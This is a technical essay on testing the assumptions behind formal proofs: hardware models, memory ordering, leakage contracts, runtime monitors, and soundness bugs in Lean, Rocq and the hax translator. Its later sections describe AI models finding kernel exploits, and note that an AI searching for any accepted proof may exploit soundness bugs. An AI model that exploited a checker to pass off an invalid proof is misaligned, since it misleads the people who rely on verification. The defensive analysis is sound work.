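A proof about machine code needs a model of the processor's instructions. s2n-bignum's developers wrote their models by hand from the Intel, AMD and Arm manuals. Whenever the project's automatic checks run, a program spends 30 minutes on eight processor cores testing the models. It picks random instructions and random contents for the registers, the processor's small internal stores, then runs each instruction through the model and on a real processor and compares the results.

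Sometimes there is no single correct hardware behavior for a model to match. For example, the multiplication instruction IMUL sets certain status bits differently on different x86 processors. The s2n-bignum model allows for this variation, so the proofs hold whichever values a processor produces. The ARM model that Murray and van Oorschot examined did not allow for such variation, since it represented every "UNKNOWN" result by one fixed value.

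Testers mainly need to look for chips that do something the model rules out, because the proof doesn't apply to those chips. If the model permits behaviour that no chip shows, the proof is harder to complete but still valid.

In *sail-x86*, Ueyama and Shinagawa (2026) used Anthropic's Claude to translate Intel's manual into a formal model. The model covers 4,043 of the manual's 4,218 instructions, and most of the work took about four weeks. Claude also had to write a test for each new instruction, but the expected answer came from a real processor, so Claude's misreadings of the manual could not make it wrong.

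The tests use values that are likely to cause trouble, such as 0, −1 and the largest number that fits. For an instruction like ADD, the researchers combined 30 values for each of the two inputs into 900 pairs and repeated the tests for four sizes of number. They also tested errors such as division by zero, and compared the model with Intel and AMD processors.

They then ran whole operating systems on the model, including Linux, FreeBSD and Windows 95. This exposed mistakes that tests of single instructions had missed, for example in how the processor handles errors and switches between privilege levels. Such mistakes appear only when several mechanisms interact. The work also uncovered a bug in Intel's manual and a case where Linux relies on behaviour that the manual leaves undefined. Linux still works on today's chips, but a future chip could follow the manual and break it.

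Roessle, Verbeek and Ravindran (2019) compared their model with real x86-64 hardware as part of the proof. They turned test cases from the hardware into millions of lemmas about the model and proved them automatically.

Results for less thoroughly tested models suggest that this effort is worthwhile. In *InSPECtor*, Chesser, Quirk and colleagues (2026) examined the processor descriptions in Ghidra, a tool for analysing compiled programs. Their software generates an instruction for each path through the rules that a description uses to recognise instructions, so it tests rare instructions as well as common ones. Comparison with real hardware revealed more than 38,920 discrepancies, which the researchers traced to 125 bugs. Ghidra's descriptions are written for human analysts, so their error rate may not carry over to models written for proofs, although writing either kind involves transcribing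 manuals that run to thousands of pages.

### The rest of the chip

Instruction models leave out the memory controllers and devices that share a chip with the processor. For these too, outsiders often have only the manufacturer's manual. In *Sockeye*, Fiedler, Häussermann and colleagues transcribed the security-related parts of the manuals for eight hardware platforms into models. They then used an automatic solver to search each model for ways to break a stated security property.

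One platform was the ThunderX-1, a server chip that divides memory into secure and non-secure regions. The researchers modelled it and asked whether non-secure software could change secure memory in two steps. The solver found that it could, by first writing to the register that controls access to a region, which opens secure memory to everyone, and then writing to that memory. When they tried this on the hardware, the researchers found that non-secure software could change those registers. The current vendor, Marvell, confirmed the fault, found that it also affected newer processors, and issued a fix.

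The manual had described the registers correctly. The false assumption was that a chip with secure regions would also protect the settings that define them. Random tests would have had little chance of writing the right value to the right register, but the researchers could use the model to identify exactly what to try. They also found two critical errors in other manuals, and a proof based on either error would not have matched the real hardware.

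### Two threads and a flag

Suppose the write gate uses two threads, which are parts of a program that run at the same time. The first stores an approved path in memory and then sets a flag. The second waits for the flag, reads the path and writes the file. On an Arm processor, the second thread can find the flag set and still read the old path, because the processor may reorder the first thread's stores or the second thread's reads. *Weak Memory Model Formalisms* (2025) lists this outcome as possible on Arm and RISC-V but impossible on x86. A proof that assumes the x86 order would not apply to an Arm machine unless the developers add instructions that enforce that order.

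The rules for such reordering form a processor's memory model. Researchers test it with litmus tests, very short programs in which one outcome shows that the processor reordered something. They run each program a huge number of times and count how often that outcome appears.

Nagarajan (2026), in *Do Apple M-Series Processors Enforce the Compound Memory Model?*, checked a memory model against Apple's M1 and M2 chips. These chips can run some threads under Arm's memory rules and others under stricter rules like those of x86, but Apple has not specified how the two kinds of thread behave together. Nagarajan proposed a model that covers both and ran 936 litmus tests, each 600 million times on each machine. No run produced an outcome that the model forbids.

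If a test never produces a forbidden outcome, that may only mean that the two threads never ran at the right moment to interfere. Nagarajan therefore gave nearly every forbidden outcome a control, an almost identical program without the feature that enforces the order. A count of zero was treated as evidence only if the control produced the outcome on the same machine. For one type of reordering, in which a store takes effect before an earlier read, the controls never produced the outcome either, so Nagarajan relied on how manufacturers typically build processors.

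Some outcomes are extremely rare. A certain Arm instruction reads memory and then writes to it, and Arm's rules allow the write to complete after a later read. In 25 billion runs, this happened four times on Apple's M2 and twice on the M1, but it had not happened in an earlier 600 million runs on either machine. At the M2's rate, one would expect about 0.1 occurrences in 600 million runs, so seeing none was the most likely result and did not show that the chip prevents this reordering.

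Both machines also kept some operations in order where the rules do not require it. Nagarajan left this extra ordering out of the proposed model because it was seen on only two machines and Apple has not promised it. The write gate's developers should not rely on such ordering either, or their proof may stop applying when the owner buys a new computer.

One conflict in the evidence remains. Tests from around 2024, run on macOS with a third-party extension, reportedly produced outcomes that the proposed model forbids. Nagarajan ran the same two tests under Linux and did not see those outcomes. The setups differed in the operating system and in how they switched the chip's mode, but nobody has shown that these differences explain the conflicting results.

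### Spectre and leakage contracts

A model can predict the result of every instruction correctly and still omit something that matters for security. A three-instruction program from *Hide and Seek with Spectres* (2023) shows how:

1. Compare register A with 10.
2. If they differ, jump to the end.
3. Load data from the memory address in register B.

If A contains 7, the program never reaches the third instruction, so in a model of its results, B has no effect. A real processor often predicts the outcome of the comparison and starts on the next instructions before the comparison is finished. If the prediction is wrong, the processor loads the data at address B and then discards the result, but the data remain in the cache, a small, fast memory that different programs share. Another program can time its own memory accesses to work out which part of the cache has changed, and so learn something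 about B. Spectre-type attacks use such wrong predictions to extract secrets.

The functional model correctly predicts the final value of every register in this program, but it lacks a leakage contract, which states what running a program may reveal. According to *AMuLeT* (2025), a contract has two parts. One lists what each instruction reveals, such as the address it loads from. The other describes which instructions can make the processor run ahead on a guess. A simple contract called CT-SEQ assumes no guessing, while CT-COND includes wrong guesses at conditional jumps.

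A processor violates a contract if somebody can find a program *p*, two inputs *i* and *i′*, and a starting state *μ* of the processor's internals for which

*Contract(p, i) = Contract(p, i′)* but *Measure(p, i, μ) ≠ Measure(p, i′, μ)*.

*Contract* is what the contract predicts an observer will learn, and *Measure* is what an observer can measure, for example in the cache. In the three-instruction program, let A be 7 in both inputs and B differ. CT-SEQ predicts that the observer learns nothing in either case, but the cache can differ between the two inputs, which violates CT-SEQ. CT-COND lists the address of the wrongly guessed load, so its predictions for the two inputs differ and the same measurement does not violate it.

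Testers can apply this definition without knowing how the chip works inside. *Revizor* (2021) generated random programs, ran them on Intel processors and looked for violations. It rediscovered Spectre and other known vulnerabilities, and found new variants.

Oleksenko, Solt and colleagues (2025), in *Enter, Exit, Page Fault, Leak*, extended the method to the boundaries that are supposed to separate programs from each other, including those between two virtual machines and between an ordinary program and the operating system. Each test contains a victim and an attacker. The researchers change the victim's secret data, keep everything else the same, and check whether the attacker's measurements change. The contract permits some leakage, such as the addresses the victim uses, because operating systems generally tolerate it.

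Because these measurements are noisy, the researchers first took 15 for each input, and if two inputs seemed to differ, they increased the number step by step to 320. They reported a leak only if a statistical test still found a difference at 320 measurements.

On three Intel and three AMD processors, they ran almost 30 million programs over 88 machine-days. They found four new leaks and all six known ones that their setups could reveal, with only two false alarms. The most serious new leak was on an AMD Zen 4 processor, where one virtual machine could read, one bit at a time, data that another had recently used. Another leak showed that AMD processors had a type of vulnerability that an AMD white paper had ruled out, so an assumption like A5 based on that white paper would have been false.

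The new leaks are strong evidence that such assumptions fail on real chips. A search that finds nothing is much weaker evidence that they hold. Oleksenko and colleagues built each test setup around conditions in which a known type of leak could occur, so their tests could miss a leak that needs different conditions.

Proofs about software depend on these contracts. Since late 2025, the s2n-bignum developers have proved for many functions that secrets affect neither the sequence of instructions nor the memory addresses. They acknowledge that the time the hardware takes to execute an instruction may still vary. *Granite* gives an example from HACL*, which assumes that multiplication always takes the same time, although it may not on some ARM and older x86 platforms.

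### Replacing tests with a proof

The Granite team designed a small processor and proved that its timing respects a leakage contract. Under the contract, the number of clock cycles a program takes can depend only on public information and on listed events, such as the addresses of memory accesses, the direction of each conditional jump and whether either number in a multiplication is zero. The processor guesses the outcome of jumps, so it could have had leaks like Spectre. The proof rules these out without referring to any particular attack, so it also covers timing attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

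The proof compares the processor with a shadow copy. The copy has dummy data in place of the secrets and receives only the events that the contract lists. For example, when the real processor loads from an address that depends on a secret, the copy receives the address but not the secret. The team proved that both always take the same number of cycles, so anything that affects the timing must be public or on the contract's list.

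The team also found a mistake in the contract while attempting the proof. When a device interrupts the processor, the processor jumps to an address that software has stored in a special register, so what the software writes there can affect what an observer sees. The first version of the contract omitted this effect, as had earlier work on RISC-V software, and the team could not complete the proof until they added it. People who verify only software take the contract as given, so they would have had no reason to notice the omission.

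This processor core does not need to be tested with random programs for timing leaks that the contract excludes, but the assumptions about everything around the core still need checking. The team models memory as a single unit whose response time can depend on the address but not on the stored data, and did not verify any real memory system. They checked that standard tools can turn the main circuit into a layout for a reprogrammable chip, but did not test the result in a complete system. The theorem does not cover power consumption or attacks by someone with physical access.

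The processor is also much simpler than a commercial one. It runs a single thread and supports only some RISC-V instructions. This kind of proof needs the hardware design's source code, which manufacturers rarely publish. The owner of the write gate has probably bought an ordinary computer, so they can only test its processor from outside.

### Checking the model while the system runs

A tester can run a program on a chip billions of times, but cannot try every floor, gust of wind or pedestrian a robot may meet. World models for AI systems would face the same difficulty on a larger scale. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) explains that a safety proof about a physical system applies only as far as the model is adequate. ModelPlex, a method by Mitsch and Platzer, therefore checks the model against reality while the system is running.

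Take an invented delivery cart that must not hit a wall. Its control software makes a decision every 0.1 seconds, and the model assumes that the brakes slow the cart by at least 2 metres per second every second. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) writes the theorem for such a system as

*A → [α\*] S*.

Here *A* describes where the cart may start, *α* is one round of control and movement, the star means any number of rounds, and *S* is the safety property. In words, if the cart starts in a permitted state, it will not have hit the wall after any number of rounds that follow the model.

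ModelPlex uses the model to derive a condition for a single round, which holds if some run of *α* leads from the last observed state to the current one. It translates this condition into arithmetic that a computer can evaluate quickly, and proves the translation correct. If the real cart passes the check in every round, the theorem covers its movement.

For the cart, there would be two main checks. The first concerns decisions. Let *d* be the distance to the wall, *v* the speed, *a* the acceleration that the software wants, *T* the 0.1 seconds between decisions and *b* the assumed braking. The cart may accelerate only if it could still stop in time afterwards:

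*d ≥ vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b)*.

At 4 metres per second, with a desired acceleration of 1 metre per second every second, the right-hand side is about 4.6 metres. If the wall is only 4.5 metres away, the monitor rejects the decision and brakes instead. The decision-making software does not need a proof, because the monitor catches any choice the model does not permit.

The second check, on the surroundings, is that the cart's speed falls by at least 0.2 metres per second in each round while it brakes. If it falls by less, the braking assumption is false, and the cart has to switch to an action that is safe without that assumption. The HACMS ground vehicle's poor braking model was this kind of mistake.

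### What the monitor takes for granted

A monitor can detect a false assumption too late. Suppose the cart begins to brake 4 metres from the wall at 4 metres per second, which according to the model is just enough room. The floor is wet, so the brakes achieve only half the assumed deceleration. After 0.1 seconds the speed has dropped to 3.9 metres per second instead of 3.8, and the monitor correctly reports a problem. But on this floor the cart needs 8 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at about 2.8 metres per second.

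The developers therefore still need tests before the cart goes into use. If they measure braking on wet and dusty floors, they can use a more cautious value in the proof, but the cart must then stay further from walls. The cart could also brake briefly while it still has plenty of room, so the monitor detects a slippery floor earlier.

The monitor also needs correct measurements. Suppose the cart calculates its speed from the rotation of its wheels. If the wheels lock on a very slippery floor, the sensor reports that the cart has stopped while it is still sliding. The monitor then records excellent braking, because the locked wheels also make the speed reading wrong. The 2018 work extends ModelPlex to systems that cannot observe their state exactly, but developers still have to specify how far a measurement can be from the true value. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), written by participants in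 a US National Science Foundation workshop, likewise identifies the lack of ground truth during operation as a limit on monitoring AI systems.

The monitor's own code may also contain mistakes. Copilot, a tool that NASA uses, generates monitors in C from a more abstract description. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* describes several bugs in Copilot that were found by comparing the generated code with the descriptions. One function should have returned the sign of a number, but for zero the C code returned 1 instead of 0. A proof that the code matches the description rules out such bugs, but somebody must still check that the description contains the right condition.

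The owner of the write gate can use the same idea, with the advantage that the gate, unlike the cart, can wait. The shim could open the file without changing it, get the opened file's actual location from the operating system, and write only if that location is inside `/work`. If another program had replaced a folder with a link after the gate's check, the shim would detect the change before writing. This approach relies on the operating system to report an open file's location correctly, which is a much narrower assumption than A3, but it would still miss a hard link.

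## How are proof checkers and compilers tested?

Assumption A4 covers the tools behind the write gate's proof. If the proof checker accepts an invalid proof, the gate's theorem may be false. If the compiler makes a mistake, the theorem can be true of the source code but not of the running program.

In Lean and Rocq, people rarely write out every step of a proof. They give short commands, and large programs turn these into a proof object that contains all the steps. The proof-checking kernel then checks each step against the rules of the logic. The kernel should reject a wrong step whatever produced it, even if the programs that build the proof have bugs. Nobody has to trust the AI agents that did most of the proving in *Scaling Verification* for this reason, but a bug in the kernel itself could let a wrong proof through.

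A soundness bug lets the kernel accept a false statement. Researchers usually demonstrate one by making the kernel accept `False`, a statement that should have no proof. Anything follows from a contradiction, so someone with a proof of `False` can add one line to prove either that the write gate is safe or that it is unsafe. While the bug exists, the kernel's approval alone is not enough to establish any theorem. But the bug does not make existing theorems false, and a proof that never relies on the faulty step is still valid. Its owner can confirm this by rechecking the proof with a corrected kernel.

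When a Lean kernel accepts `False`, the cause is probably a programming mistake rather than a flaw in Lean's logic. Earlier work by Werner and Carneiro showed that this logic is free of contradictions if and only if a certain set theory is. That theory adds to the usual axioms of mathematics the assumption that infinitely many very large sets of a particular kind exist. Bresolin and Mamino (2026), in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, strengthen the link by showing that both systems prove the same statements of second-order arithmetic, a formal language about whole numbers and sets of them.

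### Csmith and a crashed prover

Testers were running random programs through compilers long before AI models could help. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues describe Csmith, which generates random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and checked whether the outputs differed. They found more than 325 previously unknown bugs, a few of them in CompCert.

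The wrong code that CompCert produced came from errors outside its proof. Part of the front end, which reads the C source, had no proof at the time and misinterpreted some programs. In another case, CompCert produced PowerPC instructions containing a number too large for the 16 bits available. The formal model of the processor left out that limit, so the proof did not rule the instructions out. The assembler, which turns instructions into bytes, rejected them. By early 2011, about six years of processor time spent on testing had revealed no case in which the newest version of CompCert silently produced wrong code, though every other compiler in the study had such bugs.

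The tools that run a proof check can fail in simpler ways. IronFleet's build tool, NuBuild, missed a crash in the prover because it stopped reading the verifier's output at the error count, which did not include crashes. Mismatched libraries caused that crash, but a shortage of memory could also have caused one. NuBuild could also spread the work over many machines, so a single faulty machine could have let unproved files through. Developers were unlikely to notice, because the build took about as long as usual.

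Fonseca and colleagues recommend that verifiers fail safely by treating any unexpected event as a failed proof. NuBuild needed to look for the crash message first. The other verifier reported no errors after an interruption because it handled only one type of exception, and the fix was to catch every type.

The researchers' toolkit also gives the verifier proofs that must fail and raises an alarm if one passes. These sanity checks caught the NuBuild and library faults, but not the interruption bug. Fonseca and colleagues want developers to run the checks in the environment where they build the released program, since a fault may exist on only one machine. The write gate's owner could add a file with the assertion 0 = 1 to every build, and stop the build if the checker accepts it.

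This shows only that the checker rejects an obviously false claim. Fooling a working kernel takes a much stranger proof, and in 2026 AI models turned out to be good at constructing such proofs.

### The search for False in 2026

In March, Stérin had Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 search for proofs of `False`. With tips from experts, it found seven in Rocq in about 72 hours. It found none in Lean's official kernel but three in two alternative Lean kernels.

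The results matched the reputations of the two systems. *Lean4Lean* (2024) describes periodic reports of soundness bugs in Rocq, then called Coq, whose kernel has many interacting features. Lean's designers wanted a simpler kernel, and nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel during its release history. But Lean's clean result in March lasted only four months.

In July, Patrick Hulin found a soundness bug in Lean's kernel, number 14484, with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The kernel should reject any definition that contains a variable with no meaning outside the proof in progress. It checked ordinary definitions and theorems for this, but not definitions marked "opaque". A malicious meta program (code that runs while Lean builds a proof) could use this gap to make the kernel accept any theorem. Lean's release notes (2026) for 22 July say the bug created no new danger, because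 such a program has to run in the same process as the kernel, where it can already cheat more directly.

Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if it is repeatedly halved when even, and tripled and increased by one when odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Lean accepted the disproof, which contained no gaps marked `sorry`.

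The disproof was invalid. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), traces it to the way the kernel handles data types defined in terms of themselves, such as a tree whose branches form a list of smaller trees. For such a type, the kernel generates a helper type. If the list type had a parameter that its contents never used, the parameter disappeared from the helper type before the kernel had checked it, so a proof could hide a meaningless expression there. Lean's normal front end does check the parameter, so only a metaprogram that sends the definition straight to the kernel could exploit the bug. On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it. The Lean team had a fix an hour later.

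The developers then searched the kernel for similar mistakes. Lean's release notes (2026) for 10 August list twelve kernel changes. Five of them fix soundness bugs, including the two from July.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used the company's internal models to find three more routes to `False`, which the Lean team fixed in a patch release on 21 August. According to Lean's notes (2026) for that release, they worked quite differently from one another:

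- To save time, the kernel remembered which expressions it had found equal and put them into groups. Its equality test sometimes fails to recognise that two expressions are equal. After matching A with B and B with C, the kernel would accept A and C as equal, though it might have answered no if asked directly. A carefully built proof used these changing answers to create a data type whose rules contradicted each other.
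- Lean treats all proofs of the same statement as identical. It must therefore stop anyone from extracting data from a proof, or two "identical" proofs could yield 0 and 1. When the kernel could not tell whether something was a proof, it answered "no" and allowed the extraction.
- The Lean runtime counts how many parts of a program are using an object in memory. On a computer with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, a proof could make this 32-bit counter overflow. The runtime then released memory that the kernel was still using. Like the overflow that kirancodes.me found through lean-zip, this was a fault in the runtime.

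The fix for the extraction bug follows the fail-safe principle, so the kernel now reports an error if its check is inconclusive. The developers also had to fix a second copy of the old check in another file.

The same release stopped using an old version of GMP, a library for calculating with very large numbers. That version had bugs that could produce wrong results in rare cases, so a kernel that relies on it could accept a false calculation even if the kernel's own code is correct.

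### Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines

The security company Trail of Bits found a different kind of fault while using GPT-5.6 to try out a new code review method. Lean's `native_decide` runs compiled code, which is faster than having the kernel do the calculation, but the result is correct only if the compiled code agrees with the function's definition in Lean's logic.

The compiled version of one function did not match its logical definition. The function extracts part of a text. If asked for one byte at an extremely distant position, it should return an empty text according to its definition, but the compiled version returned the whole original text. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* uses this mismatch to prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, and from there "proves" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines.

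Trail of Bits points out that this is not a kernel bug. The list of axioms behind the false theorem includes an extra one from `native_decide`, so an axiom audit would reveal that the proof depends on compiled code, but not that the code was wrong. The fault affected all stable versions of Lean up to 4.33.1. The Lean team merged a fix for a related memory problem about three hours after the report, fixed the mismatch within five days, and included both fixes in the release of 14 September.

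Theorems that depend on `native_decide` need tests that compare the compiled functions with their logical definitions, including on inputs that no ordinary program would supply.

### Defences against a malicious proof

Lean's guide to validating proofs separates honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which are meant to deceive the user. For honest attempts, Lean's normal check and the list of axioms are usually enough. A more careful user can also recheck the stored proofs with the kernel in a fresh process, which catches theorems that were added without a kernel check.

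For a possibly malicious proof, the guide recommends a tool called comparator. The user writes the theorem statement in a trusted file. Comparator builds the submitted proof inside a sandbox, where the proof's code cannot affect the rest of the machine, and exports the finished proof as data. Outside the sandbox, it runs the data through the kernel and checks that the theorem proved matches the one in the trusted file. It also allows only axioms on a specified list. In the sample configuration on Lean's page about comparator, that list contains the three standard axioms.

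Comparator blocked bug 14484 because the malicious code never ran in the same process as the kernel that made the final check. It did not block the Collatz bug, because the false step was part of the exported proof, which comparator passed to the same faulty kernel. Comparator can also run nanoda, an independent Lean kernel written in Rust, but this option is off in the sample configuration.

These external checkers can't check proofs that use `native_decide`, because they have no access to Lean's compiler. The guide describes compiled evaluation as generally trustworthy when honest authors use it through certain standard proof commands. If anyone may use it freely, the trusted base includes every compiled replacement for a logical definition. For a safety case, avoiding `native_decide` is simplest, even if the proofs take longer to check.

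The developers have also made the kernel verify that each rule it creates for calculating with a new data type produces a result of the right type. According to Lean's notes (2026) for the September release, this check rejects only definitions that were already faulty. The kernel also refuses to calculate numbers that take up more than 128 megabytes, unless the user raises the limit.

In October, Lean added the `lake check` command, which exports a whole project and checks it again in a sandbox. Its `--paranoid` option adds four other kernels and a version of the official kernel that stops if it detects corrupted memory. One of the four, con-leche, comes with a proof that it is consistent, meaning that everything it accepts has a model in set theory. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), Claude wrote the kernel and the proof under close supervision by Joachim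 Breitner. The proof rules out programming mistakes in con-leche's checking code that would let it accept `False`.

The official Lean kernel checked that proof, but a bug in that kernel could matter only if Claude's proof happened to exploit it, and other kernels can check the same proof. The more practical worry is that con-leche is itself a Lean program, so a bug in Lean's compiler or runtime could still make it accept a false theorem. Breitner therefore used AI to translate it into Rust, and proved that the Rust version, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. For both versions to accept a false proof, it would have to get past two different compilers and runtimes.

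### Two checkers and one false proof

A second proof checker can catch false proofs that the first one accepts. If each checker wrongly accepts one false proof in a thousand, and their mistakes are unrelated, both will accept about one in a million, assuming that false proofs arrive at random. This assumption fails when someone is trying to deceive the checkers, because that person can choose which proof to submit.

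The Collatz disproof passed both the official Lean kernel and a week-old version of nanoda because the two checkers had unrelated bugs. The official kernel left one spot unchecked. Nanoda checked that spot but failed to verify a name in one type of expression. The disproof used that type of expression in that spot, so neither checker caught the problem. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen a report of the nanoda bug. Breitner suggested instead that models capable of finding the Lean bug had only just become available.

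de Moura concludes that independent checking still works, since the false proof needed two separate bugs, and that users must keep both checkers up to date. Lean's release notes (2026) for 28 July give the same advice about updates. The first part of this conclusion is a little generous. An attacker who can find a bug in each checker and combine them in one proof has to do more work, perhaps two or three times as much, but not a thousand times as much.

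Two checkers can also share a flaw. The developers of a second kernel often study or copy the original, and some of the 2026 bugs affected more than one:

| Flaw in the official kernel or its runtime | nanoda | lean4lean, a kernel written in Lean |
|---|---|---|
| Unused parameter escapes checking (Collatz) | Does not have it, but an older version had another bug that let the disproof through | Has the same flaw, because this part is a port of the official code |
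| Equality answers depend on earlier questions | Rejects both known exploits | Not reported |
| Data extracted from a proof | Accepts the same false proof | Probably does not have it |
| Memory counter overflows | Not affected | Not reported, but it uses the same runtime |

The Lean Kernel Arena is a public test suite for Lean checkers. In late November it ran 36 checkers, some of them variants of each other, on 97 invalid proofs. The official kernel and nanoda rejected all 97. Nine other checkers accepted at least one, and six of these accepted the same proof. A perfect score shows that a checker resists known tricks, many of which exploit bugs the developers have already fixed, but it is weak evidence that the checker would resist new ones.

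Lawrence Paulson, who developed the proof assistant Isabelle, objects to checking proofs with a second program in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), comparing the practice to towing a spare car that breaks down too. Isabelle's kernel provides only basic rules of inference and prevents the rest of the program from creating theorems any other way, so Isabelle doesn't need to store large proof objects. Systems such as Lean do store them, partly so that a second program can check them. As of 30 July, Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed.

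Within a month, nanoda provided a partial counterexample by rejecting both exploits of the equality bug. It did not discover the bug, which OpenAI's models had already found by attacking the official kernel. But a user who also ran nanoda would have been safe if someone had submitted either exploit as a genuine proof. Paulson's preference for small kernels is still reasonable, because both the Collatz bug and the equality bug involved complicated features that Lean's kernel has to support. A small kernel does not guarantee soundness, though, and Paulson acknowledges soundness bugs in Isabelle.

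A second checker is worth having, especially against accidents and runtime faults. It helps most if different people wrote it, in a different language and without copying the original's design. The write gate's owner could run nanoda and con-leche alongside the official kernel, but should not multiply their failure rates together in the safety case.

### Deliberate input and fast fixes

Lean's developers stress that all three of OpenAI's routes to `False` need deliberately constructed input. According to Lean's September notes, these routes matter when someone checks proofs from an untrusted source, not when a team checks its own ordinary source code. This is a strong reply for proofs that people write by hand, because nobody is likely to overflow a 32-bit counter by accident or to send the kernel a malformed definition that the front end would have rejected.

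The reply is weaker for proofs by AI systems. Lean's guide puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the malicious category. An AI system that searches for any proof the checker will accept may find a soundness bug without anyone intending to cheat, because an invalid proof that passes counts as a success. People also can't read millions of lines of AI-written proof, so the kernel is often the only check.

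The fixes came soon after the faults were reported, but the text-cutting fault existed in every stable version up to 4.33.1, and an attacker could have used it before anyone reported it. A fix also helps only those who install it. The write gate's safety case should record which versions of which checkers accepted the proof. The owner should keep the exported proof and check it again whenever a soundness fix comes out.

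The number of bugs found in 2026 doesn't show how many remain. Later searches used stronger models and found faults in code that had passed an earlier search, so another month without new bugs would be weak evidence that the kernel is sound. Con-leche's consistency proof is better evidence about the part of the problem it covers, because it doesn't depend on how hard anyone has searched.

### Translating Rust for the prover

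Even a perfect kernel can accept a proof about the wrong program. If the write gate is written in Rust and its proof in F*, for example, a translator such as Cryspen's hax has to produce F* code that means the same as the Rust code. Otherwise, the theorem will be about a different program.

Hax translates Rust into F* in 35 steps. Each step removes a feature of Rust that F* lacks, such as variables that change their value. Symbolic Software points out that nobody has proved that these steps preserve the program's meaning. The proof libraries also add risk, because they introduce 113 operations as axioms without defining them.

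To show that such gaps matter, Kobeissi constructed five examples from well-known cryptographic algorithms. Hax translates all five without a warning, and the Rust programs pass ordinary functional tests:

| Example | What the Rust program does | What the F* version misses |
|---|---|---|
| ML-DSA signing | Repeats a calculation until the result is safe to publish | What happens inside the loop |
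| ML-KEM arithmetic | In a release build, a number that grows too large silently wraps around | The wrapping, because the model assumes the program stops |
| Ed25519 key preparation | Sets a bit that it should clear | The error, because the developer told F* to assume the bit was clear |
| ML-KEM sampling | Repeats until it has enough numbers below 3329 | What happens inside the loop |
| ChaCha20 encryption | Rotates the bits of a number by 16, 12, 8 and 7 places | What a rotation does |

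The loop problem in ML-DSA comes from a default setting. To reason about a loop, F* needs a quantity that decreases with each iteration. If the developer supplies none, hax uses the constant 0. F* then requires 0 to be less than 0, which is impossible, so it cannot prove anything about the loop's effect. Without the loop, an attacker could recover the secret key from roughly 1,000 signatures. If a developer reversed the loop's condition, hax would produce an equally useless model.

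The Ed25519 example is a small version of a soundness bug. Hax's `assume!` command does nothing in the Rust program but adds an axiom to the F* proof. Here the axiom contradicts the code, so F* can prove any later claim in the function. Hax offers this command deliberately, and a reviewer can find every use with a text search.

F* fully accepts three of the five examples: the arithmetic, Ed25519 and ChaCha20. The other two, which contain loops, fail the full check because of an unrelated limitation in F*'s solver. That failure would warn a developer who ran the full check, but Symbolic Software reports that projects using hax tend to admit such modules without proof.

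Tests can detect some of these problems, despite the claim that they cannot. The ChaCha20 program is correct, so a test has nothing to detect. If its rotations were changed to 15, 11, 7 and 6 places, F* would still accept it, but it would fail the official test vectors. Symbolic Software itself says that functional tests would catch the reversed ML-DSA loop. It says only a direct test of the prepared Ed25519 key would expose the wrong bit. However, that bit also changes the public key, so a comparison with published key pairs should reveal it. The arithmetic problem appears only if a caller skips a necessary step, and testers can look for it by skipping that step in a release build.

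The examples show what a successful hax proof can fail to cover, and the gaps affect features that real cryptographic code uses, such as loops and rotations. None of the examples is a fault in the libcrux library that Cryspen distributes. Symbolic Software also confirmed by experiment that hax handles simpler code correctly. For loops with a fixed number of rounds, F* must prove the stated result, and it rejects code that does not produce it.

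Some gaps are easy to close. The default for loops takes one line to fix, and Symbolic Software told hax's maintainers about it before publication. Developers could replace the axiom for rotations with a definition, as HACL* already does. Others are more basic. Hax discards Rust's references, which let several parts of a program use the same data, and does not model code that runs automatically when a program has finished with a value. Symbolic Software thinks hax would have to start from a later stage of Rust's compilation to fix these, as the translator Aeneas does.

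Cryspen does not appear to have responded directly to the hax paper. Symbolic Software quotes Cryspen as writing in February, two months before the paper came out, that it would like to know if its code generation tools had introduced a bug. Cryspen's later work on testing the models of Rust's core library addresses part of the problem, since such tests can expose a model that behaves differently from the real function, but they can't expose a loop that disappears from the proof.

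A project that depends on a translator can use negative testing. The tester puts a deliberate error in the Rust code, such as reversing a loop's condition or changing a rotation from 16 places to 15, then translates the code again and runs the full proof check. If the check still passes, the project needs either a better model or ordinary tests of the compiled program.

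## How much confidence does testing the assumptions add?

Confidence in a claim is the probability an assessor assigns to the claim being true. Doubt is one minus confidence, so an assessor who is 98% confident has a doubt of 0.02. With these terms, one can calculate how much confidence a test of the write gate's assumptions adds to the case for P, the property that no request ever changes a file outside `/work`.

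### Adding up the doubts

The gate's theorem says that P holds if A1 to A5 hold. P can therefore be false only if one of the five is false, or if the five are not enough, as with the nightly job that copied files out of `/work`. It follows that

*doubt(P) ≤ doubt(A1) + … + doubt(A5) + doubt(step)*,

where "step" is the inference from the theorem and the five assumptions to P.

The doubts about the assumptions can be added even if the assumptions are not independent. Imagine 100 equally likely ways the world could be, with A1 false in 10 of them and A3 false in 8. If A1 and A3 are never false together, at least one is false in 18 cases. If A3 is false only where A1 is also false, at least one is false in 10. The sum, 18, is the worst case, so the assessor can use it without knowing how much the doubts overlap. The real doubt about P can be lower still, because P may happen to hold even when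 an assumption is false.

With invented numbers for the gate, the sum looks like this:

| Premise or step | Doubt at first | Doubt after a test of A1 |
|---|---|---|
| A1, definition of "inside" | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| A2, every request passes through the gate | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| A3, model of the file system | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| A4, proof checker and compiler | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| A5, hardware | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Step from A1–A5 to P | 0.05 | 0.05 |
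| **Upper limit on doubt in P** | **0.30** | **0.22** |

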